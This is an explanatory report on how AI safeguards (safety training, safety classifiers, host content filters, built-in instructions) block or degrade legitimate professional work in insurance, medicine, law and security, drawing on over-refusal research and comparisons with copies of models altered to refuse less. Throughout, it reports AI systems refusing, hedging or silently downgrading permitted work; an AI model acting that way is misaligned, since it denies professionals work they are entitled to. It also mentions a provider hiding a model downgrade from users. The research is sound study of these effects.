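# How general safety training and safeguards affect specialised professional uses of AI

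## What safeguards do and how they reach professional uses

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests and add filters to catch some of what the training misses. These safeguards suit a chat product that anyone can open. But insurers, clinicians, security teams and lawyers use the same models, and their work routinely involves injury, poison, intrusion and assault. Safeguards that protect the public can block that work or reduce its quality.

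In February 2026, a violence filter disrupted a forensic engineering firm's use of an AI assistant to search its own case files. JDA (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that searches for forklift accidents failed because the filter reacted to the accident descriptions. Court records and insurance claims contain the same descriptions. This is an *off-target effect*, a loss of usefulness in legitimate specialised work caused by a safety change made for another purpose.

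### From provider to professional user

Professionals reach AI models through providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or hosts it for others, and often one company does the development and another the hosting. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude Fable 5 model directly and also through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which act as hosts. A deployer builds the model into its own product or workflow. The professional who types the question usually sees only the deployer's interface.

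Control over safeguards shrinks with each step away from the developer. Only the developer can retrain the model or rewrite the checks that ship with it, and it does so on its own timetable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an update to the company's biology safeguard reached its own apps and platform on August 6, 2026, and was due to reach outside cloud platforms later. Until then, two deployers of the same model could get different results for the same question, depending on which platform they used.

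A host adds its own filters, sets their defaults and decides which customers may switch them off. It may also change them without the deployer noticing. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, described a prompt (the text sent to the model) for turning incident reports into structured data. Microsoft's filter flagged the prompt for suspected self-harm about 60 per cent of the time. Later the prompt began to pass, although the deployer had not changed it or the settings. A change by the host is the most likely explanation, but the post does not establish this.

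The deployer writes instructions for the model, picks filter thresholds within the host's limits and decides what happens after a refusal. Few people in the deployer's organisation can do even this. On Microsoft's platform, changing a "guardrail", the company's name for a set of such controls, requires the role of Foundry Account Owner or higher. The professional can do little except reword the request. Henehan, in *Why is my sensitive content blocked*, advises users of BastionGPT, an assistant for clinicians, to reword requests involving notes on child abuse or sexual misconduct.

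### Four layers of safeguards

The deepest layer is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that produce every answer. Safety training changes them so that the model declines or moderates harmful requests, and no setting on the hosting service can undo this. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters set to Lowest*, Mujtaba (2026) had loosened Microsoft's violence and self-harm filters as far as an ordinary customer can, but requests to book medical appointments still received only an apology. When Microsoft's filter blocks something, Microsoft returns an error or a marker naming the filter, so a worded apology suggests that the refusal came from the model's training or its instructions. Henehan likewise attributes some blocks on clinical text to safety measures "baked deep into the AI models", but Henehan's view is that of a vendor that did not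 build those models.

A safety classifier is a separate model that inspects requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. A developer can remove it without retraining the main model. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with classifiers and a sister model, Mythos 5, without them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories that its classifiers report: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. It warns that benign work can trigger every category except the one for reasoning extraction. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected data, so a sentence in an attached claims file can get a request blocked even if the typed words are harmless.

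These classifiers also apply when customers use the model through other cloud providers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells customers in *Claude Fable 5.1* that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models, and that their software should treat a refusal as one of the main responses it handles.

The host's content filters work in much the same way but belong to the cloud company, which applies them to models from many developers. Their default settings differ so much between hosts that this report covers them separately below.

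The fourth layer is built-in instructions, such as "do not give medical advice", which a provider or deployer places ahead of the user's request and the user normally never sees. A deployer can rewrite its own part in minutes. The forensic engineering firm told its assistant to use clinical language, but this helped only partially because the search results still contained the accident descriptions. Instructions can also trigger a classifier. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks the model to fill in a "reasoning" field, which can trigger the classifier against reasoning extraction. An insurer that wants a rationale next to every claims decision might well write such a prompt.

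How a block or refusal appears to a deployer's software depends on which safeguard produced it. A block by Microsoft's or Google's filter can appear as an error. A refusal by Anthropic's classifiers arrives as a technically successful response with the word "refusal" in one of its fields. A refusal that comes from training is ordinary text with no marker. Software that counts only errors will therefore record both kinds of refusal as successful responses.

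### How hosts set their filters by default

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes classifiers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm that rate the severity of text as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filters block text rated medium or high in both prompts and answers. Every customer can change this threshold, but turning a filter off requires approval. Only "managed customers" can apply for approval, and Microsoft says nobody can currently become a managed customer.

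Under Microsoft's severity definitions, text that uses violent terms in a medical or scientific context should count as safe, but pictures of autopsies and of crime or death scenes rate as medium severity. The default filter, working as intended, would therefore block a pathologist's photograph or a loss adjuster's picture of a fatal accident.

The setting labels are also confusing, and Microsoft's documentation describes them inconsistently. *Configure content filters* describes blocking everything from low severity upwards as the strictest configuration. Microsoft's overview of guardrails describes the "Low" setting as flagging low severity and above, yet calls it the least restrictive. The first description must be right, because a filter that starts at low severity catches more. The forensic engineering firm reported that it had set every category to "LOW", so it may have made the filter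 stricter when it was trying to loosen it.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of the models' inherent safety. The protection has therefore moved into the weights, where a deployer cannot adjust it. Some other protections stay on whatever the deployer chooses, including those against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

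If a deployer switches on the Gemini filters, they block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how bad the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up". On Google's cloud platform, the default method considers both probability and severity. Google also ties each adjustable filter on that platform to a model version and, according to its *Safety and content filters*, does not update the filter after that version's release. A deployer who stays on one version can therefore rule out an update to an adjustable filter as the cause when results change, which Donoher could not do.

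Amazon lets deployers choose whether to apply a guardrail on its Bedrock service, which they do by referring to it in the call to the model. The model developer's own classifiers still apply, as they do on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

### What counts as an off-target effect

An off-target effect is a loss of legitimate work caused by a safety change that had a purpose other than stopping that work. The loss is measured against what the same model would have delivered without the change. The safety change may be new training, a new classifier, a moved threshold or a rewritten instruction.

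A virologist might ask Claude Fable 5 for help with an experiment that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of such dual-use biology questions and does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research. The virologist loses help with legitimate work, but the block is intended, because Anthropic cannot verify who is asking and does not want strangers to have the answer. Any assessment of the safeguard should include this loss, but count it separately from unintended effects.

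Suppose the same classifier blocks a nurse's question about how long a vaccine keeps outside the refrigerator, although the answer would help nobody build a weapon. Anthropic calls its safeguards "intentionally broad", so it foresaw losses of this kind. Providers often accept a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that they knowingly block to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Blocks inside the margin still count as off-target effects, even when the provider foresaw them, because the safeguard was not meant to stop questions like the nurse's.

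The virologist's case differs from the nurse's in whether answering an unknown person would create the danger that the safeguard exists to prevent. A safeguard can apply its written rule correctly and still have an off-target effect, as when a filter blocks a loss adjuster's photograph. A safeguard can also serve more than one purpose. Anthropic's classifier for AI development enforces, among other things, a commercial term against building competing models. A loss that serves only that commercial purpose falls outside the definition, because protecting a business is not a safety purpose.

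An ordinary decline in quality falls outside it too. If a new version writes worse contract summaries because its developer trained it harder on programming, no safety change was involved. To a deployer, this looks the same as a loss caused by a safety change, since a release usually bundles safety work with everything else. Telling them apart requires *attribution*, which means showing that a particular change caused an observed loss.

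Some refusals are right even though they annoy the professional who asked. For example, a model should refuse to help a financial adviser mislead clients with a performance report that shows only the profitable years. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on requests like this, each of which breaks a professional code in law, finance or medicine, and treats refusal as the only proper response. Fine-tuning (further training on one field's material) can also weaken safety. In the test, several specialised models complied with unethical requests more readily than strong general models did.

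The most familiar off-target effect is *over-refusal*, the refusal of a legitimate request that is safe to answer. The usual measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly flags. Neither term covers all the ways a safeguard can hinder a professional's work.

### The forms the loss takes

The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | What the deployer's records show |
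|---|---|---|
| Refusal: no substantive answer | A claims handler asks for a summary of a fatal scaffolding collapse and gets an apology. | An error, a refusal marker or plain text |
| Fallback: another, usually less capable, model answers | A security tester asks which of forty flaws to fix first. The substitute model misses that two minor ones combine into a serious one. | The name of a different model |
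| Truncation: the answer stops partway | A lawyer's chronology of an assault breaks off just before the attack. | A stop marker, sometimes with the text removed |
| Degraded answer: vaguer, more hedged or less accurate | A palliative-care doctor asks how to convert one opioid dose to another and gets a wide range with advice to consult a doctor. | A normal answer |
| Wrong classification without refusal | An insurer's model sorts injury claims by cause. After an update it files more falls from ladders under self-harm. | A normal answer |

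Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but a deployer using the API has to set it up, or the professional gets a refusal. When fallback is set up, Anthropic may respond to one flagged request by sending later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. A security tester's next question may therefore go to the weaker model even if it is harmless, and the response will not carry the usual marker of the switch.

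When a safeguard cuts off an answer partway through, the user often sees it as a refusal. Anthropic tells deployers to discard any partial text, and Google clears the content of a blocked answer. A professional is most likely to see a broken-off answer when the text appears on screen as the model produces it.

Nothing marks a degraded answer or a wrong classification, so only someone who knows the right answer can catch it. A provider can also deliberately hide a downgrade. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard for frontier AI development that users could not see. Critics objected, and within days Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would make flagged requests fall back visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give deployers a reason for each refusal.

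### Why accuracy scores hide refusals

Developers and buyers mostly compare models by their accuracy on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. A refusal forces whoever runs the test to make a choice. *Raw accuracy* counts refusals as wrong and divides the correct answers by all the questions. *Answered-only accuracy* divides them by the questions that the model answered. With *r* as the share of questions refused:

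raw accuracy = answered-only accuracy × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and answers 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its raw accuracy is 76 per cent and its answered-only accuracy is 95 per cent. A weaker model that answers all 100 and gets 76 right has the same raw accuracy, so raw accuracy doesn't show whether a model refused questions or got them wrong. Answered-only accuracy doesn't show refusals at all, since a model that answers all 100 and gets 95 right would also score 95 per cent. A buyer therefore needs both figures, or one of them and the refusal rate *r*.

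Safeguards can create a very large gap between a model's accuracy on the questions it answers and its accuracy on all questions. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles set in stories, a provider-side content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 attempts that got an answer, but its accuracy across all 600 cannot exceed 2.4 per cent. Neither result is a good measure of the model's skill at puzzles, because 14 cases are few and the filter selected them.

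Accuracy measured only on answered questions can overstate a model's ability if a safeguard happens to remove the hardest ones. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) provides data to check for this. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Fable 5 scored 96.6 per cent on the questions it answered, while three models that hardly ever refused had raw scores of 94.3 to 96.0 per cent. Counting refusals as misses, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, of which 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. Most of the missed questions were therefore easy for comparable models, so the refusals are unlikely to have inflated the 96.6 per cent score.

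## Why a limit set for general chat catches professional requests

In safety training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model's weights until it refuses such requests. The pairs don't show which part of a request made it harmful. For example, a request for help stealing documents from an office filing cabinet mentions an office, a cabinet and documents as well as the theft, and the refusal is paired with the whole request. A loss adjuster who later asks how to get into a client's filing cabinet uses many of the same words, so the model may refuse that request too.

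The experiments behind this account studied safety training, not classifiers. Most used open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (weights), far smaller than the commercial models professionals use.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

When training makes a model likelier to refuse one request, it also makes the model likelier to refuse other requests that it processes in a similar way. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express this as a proportionality, in which A is a harmful training example and B is any other request:

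change in the probability of refusing B ∝ similarity between A and B

Similarity here means how much the responses to A and B depend on the same weights, so that an adjustment made for A also changes the response to B. Requests with quite different meanings can be similar in this sense. Lu and colleagues give the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a running program.

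Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. During training, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together. The two larger models eventually responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but rejection rates on the look-alikes passed 20 per cent. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed during safety training. They conclude that the similarity comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns language from a very large body of text.

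### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the harmless cues that models learn to refuse. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the harmful requests from a safety training set and told it to remove the harm and keep everything else. They call what remains a *refusal trigger*. For example, a question about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal confidential papers became a request to retrieve documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

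Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything turned down 3.6 per cent of these harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the harmless ones. It still refused 71.4 per cent when harmless examples made up most of the training signal. Xue and colleagues then rewrote the triggers to be less and less like the original harmful requests. For the most distant versions, the refusal rate of the model trained with harmless examples fell to 45.4 per cent.

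Developers usually mix general harmless examples into the training so that the model stays helpful. Xue and colleagues also replaced about 22,000 of these with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The table gives their results for Llama 3.

| Share of requests | Before safety training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
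| School mathematics refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard harmless look-alikes refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful requests prevented most of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. When the examples were less similar, refusals of everyday requests rose back to between 55 and 60 per cent, which suggests that the close resemblance prevented the refusals. A developer who wants to protect insurance work would therefore need harmless insurance examples that resemble the harmful ones, since adding more general chat would help little.

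The near-total refusal of school mathematics is not typical of safety training. Lu and colleagues saw much milder effects with a similar number of general examples. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of giving the model responses to copy, the model trained with general examples refused no mathematics but still refused 98.5 per cent of the hard look-alikes. Refusal of unrelated tasks therefore depends on how the model is trained, while refusal of look-alikes appeared under both methods.

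The wording of the refusals used in training also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock apology and an explanation of the danger. A Llama model trained on both parts answered 39 and 41 per cent of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones in two tests. When trained on the explanations alone, it answered 71 and 60 per cent. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 per cent on the other.

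Kim and Kim then tied the apology to single words. For example, they added it only to training responses for requests that contained "shoot", which made up about 51 of the 256 safety examples. The share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent, but stayed at 88 or 90 per cent when they tied the apology to a different word. For "money", the share fell further, from 60 to 36 per cent, but it also fell to 42 per cent when they tied the apology to any of the other words, so little of the drop was specific to "money". With 50 questions per word, these are differences of a few questions, but they still show that a model can learn to refuse on a single word.

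### Whether refusal is one feature or several

If a model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse requests in every field, a change made to stop it helping with weapons could also affect its answers about medicines. This would be less likely if different fields had separate mechanisms. Researchers look for these mechanisms by comparing the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, when it refuses requests and when it answers them. The average difference between the two is called a "refusal direction".

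According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, and that adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. In 2025, however, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

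Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, to give unqualified professional advice and to answer incomplete questions. The directions differed, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) typically between 0.4 and 0.6, yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2, a Google model, refusals of harmful requests rose from 50 per cent to at least 92 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from 50 per cent to at least 93 per cent. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, although at moderate strengths the directions separated harmful from harmless requests somewhat better.

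Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions only reflected subject matter. Prompts about politics and law appeared in all eleven categories, and prompts about health in ten. When the researchers kept the topics but rewrote the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal, the model's stated reasons changed to match in four of six cases. The directions therefore seem to follow the reason for refusing more than the topic. Medical requests may just activate a shared refusal switch more often, and these results don't support the idea of a separate one for medicine or law.

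Harmless requests may be less uniform than that. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 harmless tasks on sensitive text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The model wrongly refused 36.7 per cent of translation requests, 27.7 per cent of sentiment classifications and 24.0 per cent of keyword extractions, but only 1.6 per cent of requests to label parts of speech. The translation and sentiment figures rest on fewer than 50 prompts each, but the gap is wide. A court translator could be refused far more often than a linguist labelling parts of speech in the same witness statement.

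The activations also differed by task. In Llama, the best single direction captured 79.7 per cent of the refusal directions for harmful requests across tasks, but only 46.9 per cent of those for over-refusals. This gap was 32.8 percentage points in Llama but only 4.3 in Qwen and 6.2 in Gemma, so the claim that over-refusal depends on the task is well supported only for Llama. The claim is compatible with the findings of Joad and colleagues, who treated over-refusal as one category and so could not have seen differences between tasks.

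*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plots the activations of Llama 2 layer by layer to see where the model confuses harmful requests with harmless look-alikes. The two were distinguishable about halfway through the model but overlapped more and more in later layers. This suggests that the model has the information to tell them apart but fails to use it, though the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a much larger space. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction down into features for hedging, politeness and apology, and finds that only the feature that produces the stock opening has a causal effect. This fits Kim and Kim's result that stock openings in the training data increase over-refusal.

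Nearly all of this work is in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. A deployer that serves several languages cannot assume that testing in English will reveal the losses in other languages.

### Harmless questions with harmful-looking documents

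Many professional tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and send the model what they find along with the question. The forensic engineering firm's assistant worked this way. Microsoft's filter caused the assistant's failures, but safety training can cause the same problem without a filter.

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven documents, some of them harmful. One harmless question was about the clinical steps in evaluating chest pain, and one of its documents was about fake medical certification for euthanasia. Llama 3.1 refused 53.4 per cent of the harmless questions, and Qwen 1.5 refused 4.7 per cent.

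Llama refused most often in chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and least often in cybersecurity and a miscellaneous category. Qwen refused much less often, mainly in finance. Refusals also rose with the amount of harmful text. Going from three documents to seven, with the same pattern of harmful and harmless ones, increased refusals by roughly 20 to 25 per cent. A lawyer who attaches a whole case file may therefore be refused more often than one who attaches a page.

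The 53.4 per cent probably includes some responses that were not safety refusals. The prompt restricted the model to the documents supplied, and in some cases every document was harmful and may not have contained the answer. A reply that the answer was missing could have been counted as a refusal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) avoids this by counting refusals for safety separately from refusals for lack of information. Maskey and colleagues (2026) found no wrongful refusals among 30 harmless retrieval prompts given to Llama 3.1, so the rate depends on which documents come with the question.

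### The trade-off at a single threshold

A safety classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks and blocks every request above a threshold. Safety training sets no explicit threshold, but refusals behaved in much the same way in the studies by Lu and colleagues and by Joad and colleagues, rising together for harmful and harmless requests.

The scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap. A toxicologist's question about a lethal dose can score higher than a poisoner's carefully worded one. Any threshold low enough to block the poisoner's question then blocks the toxicologist's too. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more legitimate requests as well as more harmful ones.

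An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Scores are measured in standard deviations and follow bell curves of equal width. The average score is 0 for general requests, 2.33 for legitimate medical requests and 4 for harmful requests. Medical requests make up 4 per cent of legitimate traffic.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | General requests blocked | Medical requests blocked | All legitimate requests blocked |
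|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.08 | 82% | 0.1% | 23% | 1.0% |
| 2.58 | 92% | 0.5% | 40% | 2.1% |
| 2.08 | 97% | 1.9% | 60% | 4.2% |

Lowering the limit by one step catches another 10 per cent of harmful requests but also blocks another 17 per cent of medical ones. Lowering it by a second step catches only another 5 per cent of harmful requests and blocks another 20 per cent of medical ones. General users hardly notice either change.

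Harmful requests are also rare. If ten requests in 10,000 are harmful, the middle threshold stops about nine of them and blocks about 208 legitimate requests, of which 160 are medical. A provider may still accept these wrongly blocked requests as a safety margin if one successful attack could be catastrophic.

Better training can ease the trade-off by reducing the overlap between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that taught the model to tell the two apart. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way answered 71 per cent of the harmless look-alikes in one test, up from 34 per cent, while its safety score fell from 95 to 94 per cent. The quality of its answers dropped somewhat, as a judge model rated them better than the ordinary version's in 45.8 per cent of comparisons. A provider can also set different thresholds for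 different customers, such as a higher one for verified hospitals. The overlap stays the same, but those customers are no longer held to the limit set for the public.

### How an overall rate hides a loss in one field

A provider that tracks one block rate for all its legitimate traffic is looking at a weighted average. With *w* as a field's share of traffic and *b* as the block rate in that field:

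overall block rate = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

At the middle threshold in the example, 96 per cent of the traffic is general, with a block rate of 0.5 per cent, and 4 per cent is medical, with a block rate of 40 per cent:

(0.96 × 0.5%) + (0.04 × 40%) = 0.48% + 1.6% = 2.08%

The provider sees about 2.1 per cent of all requests wrongly blocked, which looks tolerable, but clinicians have 40 per cent of theirs blocked. They send 4 per cent of the traffic and receive more than three quarters of the wrongful blocks. The 40 per cent figure is invented but plausible, since one test on medical questions found a fallback rate of 48.6 per cent.

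The average can even improve while the medical rate gets worse. Suppose an update cuts the general block rate from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent but raises the medical rate from 40 to 49 per cent. The overall rate falls from 2.08 to 2.06 per cent, so the provider could truthfully announce fewer false positives even though more of clinicians' legitimate requests were being blocked. Only separate rates for each field would show this, and to calculate them the provider has to know which field each request comes from.

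### What the theory predicts

If models learn refusal from cues, they should wrongly refuse requests more often when those requests resemble harmful training examples. One test on security work found that embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, predict refusals of defenders' prompts. The theory would be less plausible if wrongful refusals were equally common in all fields, or if they were unrelated to similarity to harmful examples after accounting for question difficulty.

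Rewording a request to remove the alarming terms without changing its meaning should also reduce refusals. Adding matched harmless examples to the training should too, as Xue and colleagues found in small models. If neither had any effect on a large commercial model, that model's refusals would need another explanation, such as a written policy that it applies to the whole subject.

A stricter limit should raise block rates by more percentage points in professional fields than in general chat. The comparison has to be in points because ratios can mislead. In the example, the last step multiplies the general block rate by almost four and the medical rate by only one and a half, even though the share of requests blocked rises far more in medicine. If a stricter safeguard caught more harm without raising professional block rates, that would suggest the provider had reduced the overlap rather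 than simply shifted the threshold.

Neither part of the theory explains much about degraded answers or wrong classifications, because the experiments counted refusals and a threshold only determines whether a request gets through. For example, the theory does not explain why an insurer's model would start classifying falls from ladders as self-harm.

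## Controlled comparisons of models with and without safety training

A model might give a lawyer a vague answer because of its safety training, or because it knows little about the subject. One model's answers can't show which explanation is right. A more direct test takes two models that are alike in everything except safety training and gives both the same harmless tasks:

effect of safety training = result with safety training − result without it

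The *counterfactual* is what a model would have produced if its developer had left out safety training. Developers can build a version of a model without safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its training data excluded safety-related requests and refusals, and later training rewarded it for answering every query.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out that companies do not release versions of their models without safety training. Comparing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the two differ in their classifiers. Comparing a general model with its medical version does not isolate it either, because fine-tuning for medicine can change safety as well as medical skill. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe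 responses rose from 1.6 per cent in a Llama model to 61.2 per cent in one medical version of it.

Outside researchers usually compare an open model that has safety training with a copy altered to refuse less. This copy only approximates a model without safety training, because the alteration can damage other abilities and can leave some effects of the training in place.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, trace the term "alignment tax" to Askell and colleagues, who used it in 2021 for abilities that a model loses when its developer trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Safety Tax* (2025), which measured general reasoning rather than professional tasks, safety training cut a reasoning model's average accuracy by 7 per cent with one set of training data and by 31 per cent with another.

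### Safety cost in six languages

In August 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured what they call *safety cost*. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge finds the reduced-refusal model's answer to a harmless request more helpful than the safety-trained model's:

safety cost = P(reduced-refusal answer preferred to safety-trained answer)

At 50 per cent, neither model has the advantage. The test used 300 harmless requests worded to look harmful, taken from three tests of over-refusal. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, with instructions to prefer the more informative answer and not to reward refusals. Three native speakers checked about 100 comparisons each. When a speaker and GPT-5-mini both picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93 per cent of the time.

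| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 37% | +19 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 39% | +11 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 51% | +1 point |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning switched off) | 57% | 47% | −10 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training disadvantages people who write in other languages more than people who write in English. Only the results for Gemma and Qwen2.5 clearly support this. Llama shows almost no gap, and Qwen3 shows the reverse. The researchers attribute the Qwen3 result to its safety training having little effect outside English.

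Most of the figures are also below 50 per cent, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model. That doesn't prove that safety training improved the answers, because the alteration had weakened some of the comparison models. Gemma's average score on a set of general multilingual tests, for example, fell from 66.0 to 62.2. A single figure for the loss from safety training therefore also reflects the damage done by the alteration.

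The differences between languages are more reliable, since the damage was about the same in each language. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary requests that don't look harmful, the language gap shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma and from 11 to about zero for Qwen2.5. The gap thus depends largely on requests that resemble harmful ones, which an injury lawyer or a toxicologist may send routinely.

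Refusals explain only part of the gap in safety cost between languages. On the hardest set of requests, Gemma refused 22 per cent in English and 53 per cent in Vietnamese, while its reduced-refusal copy refused none. On the two easier sets, refusal rates differed much less between languages, yet a gap in safety cost remained. When both models answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were. For example, when asked how to test security cameras, a safety-trained Qwen model listed ten steps, while its reduced-refusal copy listed fourteen, including checks on the link to the alarm system. A security contractor who saw only the shorter list would have no way of knowing that it was slightly less complete.

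This is some of the little direct evidence on degraded answers, but the judge's instructions influenced the results. A judge told to reward information gives little credit for a caveat that a clinician might want. Answer length also contributed to the language gap, which fell by about 30 per cent when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length.

The researchers also trained their own pair of models, which comes closer to an ideal controlled comparison. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and were trained on the same 60,000 general examples. One model's training data also included 20,000 more general examples, while the other's included 20,000 safety examples in English. In English, the judge preferred the model without safety training in 58 per cent of comparisons. In the four other languages that the researchers could test, the judge preferred that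 model in only 42 per cent.

On this measure, safety training made the model somewhat less useful in English but not in other languages. The English result comes from 300 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 6 points. The safety examples replaced general ones, so the safety-trained model also received less general training.

### Security agents

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps by reading files and running commands. A refusal at any step could make it fail the whole task, whereas a refusal in a chat withholds only one answer. David and Gervais tested this in May 2026 with four official models and reduced-refusal versions of them (*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*).

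They wrote 30 small tasks in which the agent had permission to examine software with known flaws on an isolated system. The agent had to find a flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, prove that it could be triggered, confirm that a repair worked, or write a report. Each model attempted every task five times, and a program checked the results. A separate evidence score, out of five, counted whether the agent had read the right file and named the right file, function, type of flaw and supporting evidence. In the table, each arrow runs from the official model to its reduced-refusal version.

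| Model | Security tasks solved | Evidence score | Ordinary coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 3.27 → 3.91 | 0% → 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% → 10.7% | 1.64 → 4.12 | 0% → 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 3.17 → 3.21 | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0% | 2.80 → 0.21 | 1.7% → 0% |

Safety training alone does not explain why the reduced-refusal versions of Gemma did better than the official ones on David and Gervais's security tasks. The reduced-refusal versions gained even more on ordinary coding (last column), where safety training should hardly matter. The larger official Gemma model also never refused a security task, and it had no successes when told that the work was authorised.

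Problems with the test software are a more likely explanation. Google promotes Gemma 4 for coding and agent work, yet the official models solved none of the simple coding tasks. In a trial with stricter software, all 50 of the larger official model's runs failed because it used the tools incorrectly. David and Gervais then made the software more forgiving, which eliminated those errors, but none of the matching runs succeeded.

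The other two pairs show no benefit from reducing refusals. Qwen's drop from eight successes to three could easily be due to chance. The altered Llama model failed 124 of its 150 attempts because of tool errors, so the alteration had probably damaged it. No model solved the tasks that required proving a flaw could be triggered or confirming that a repair worked, so the models could not be compared on two of the five kinds of task.

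The evidence score revealed a problem that refusal counts don't measure. In one run, the official Gemma model read the correct file and wrote a plausible report that named the wrong function. A security team would waste time on that report. But the study can't show whether safety training caused the mistake, and David and Gervais reject the claim that safety training specifically suppressed security work.

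### Court rulings and confidential documents

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs small models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal cases describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. Wuhrmann and colleagues took the 100 most severe passages they found in the court's public rulings and built 5,200 requests to translate or summarise them in four languages. They ran each request three times on both Llama 3.3 70B and a copy modified to refuse less.

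The official model refused 6.8 per cent of requests and added a warning to 7.9 per cent. The copy refused none and added warnings to 5.1 per cent. The quality of matched translations fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, so the copy could do the work that the official model refused. This is stronger evidence than the security study offers, because the task stayed the same, refusals disappeared and translation quality barely changed.

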